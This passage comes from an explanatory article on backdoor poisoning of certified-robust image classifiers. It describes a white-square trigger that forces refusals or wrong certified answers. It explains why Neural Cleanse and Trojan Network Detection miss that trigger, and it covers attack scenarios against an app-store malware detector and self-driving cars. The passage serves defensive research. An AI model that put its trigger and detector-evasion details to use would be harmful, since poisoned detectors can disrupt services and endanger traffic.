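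Poisoning did not always cause refusals. At a budget of 0.05, digit networks with certified training kept certificates on 93.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on such images, averaged over the five budgets, was 8.8%, so most of those certificates must have been for the wrong digit, and a defender who answers whenever there is a certificate would have given those wrong answers. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training favours stable answers so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary one.

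### Defences against forced refusals

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean digits. Neural Cleanse and Trojan Network Detection did not detect the backdoor, because they look for a trigger that drives inputs towards one particular class, which this trigger does not do.

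They advise building a fallback that can handle the system's full load, not just the occasional difficult input seen in tests on clean data. They also call for research into proven limits on how often an adversary can force a refusal, and into certified protection against tampering with the training data.

For additive adversaries, the 2ε condition already limits which clean images an adversary can make the defender refuse. If 58.8% of clean images are classified correctly with a certified radius of 2ε, an adversary within the budget cannot force a refusal on any of them. This does not help against the backdoor, because its white square can change a pixel from black to white, a change many times larger than the budgets in the table.

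### Where refusal is affordable

How much harm a refusal does depends largely on whom it affects. At a face-recognition gate, an impostor who alters their own image wants to be let in, so a refusal defeats the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for a second form of identification in such cases, which is a small inconvenience for a genuine user whose photograph happens to be refused. But if somebody can tamper with the camera that everyone uses, every user needs the second check.

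Content moderation and malware screening fall in between. A reviewer can handle a few refused uploads, and the uploader can usually wait, but an adversary may be able to submit as many items as they like. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose malware detector has a backdoor. The trigger is hidden in a software library that many developers use, so the detector refuses harmless apps as well as malicious ones, and the reviewers fall behind until updates stop reaching users.

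A car has much less time to respond. Zhang and colleagues allow tens of milliseconds, which rules out a human reviewer, and propose a safe stop when the detector refuses an image. They think driving can tolerate cautious refusals. That seems optimistic at the refusal rates they report for larger budgets, since a car that stopped for a third of all clean images would be unusable and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind it. Safe stops would also let an adversary stop traffic by causing refusals. Lorenz and colleagues consider handing control to the driver instead, but a sticker on a road sign could then disable self-driving in every affected car that passes.
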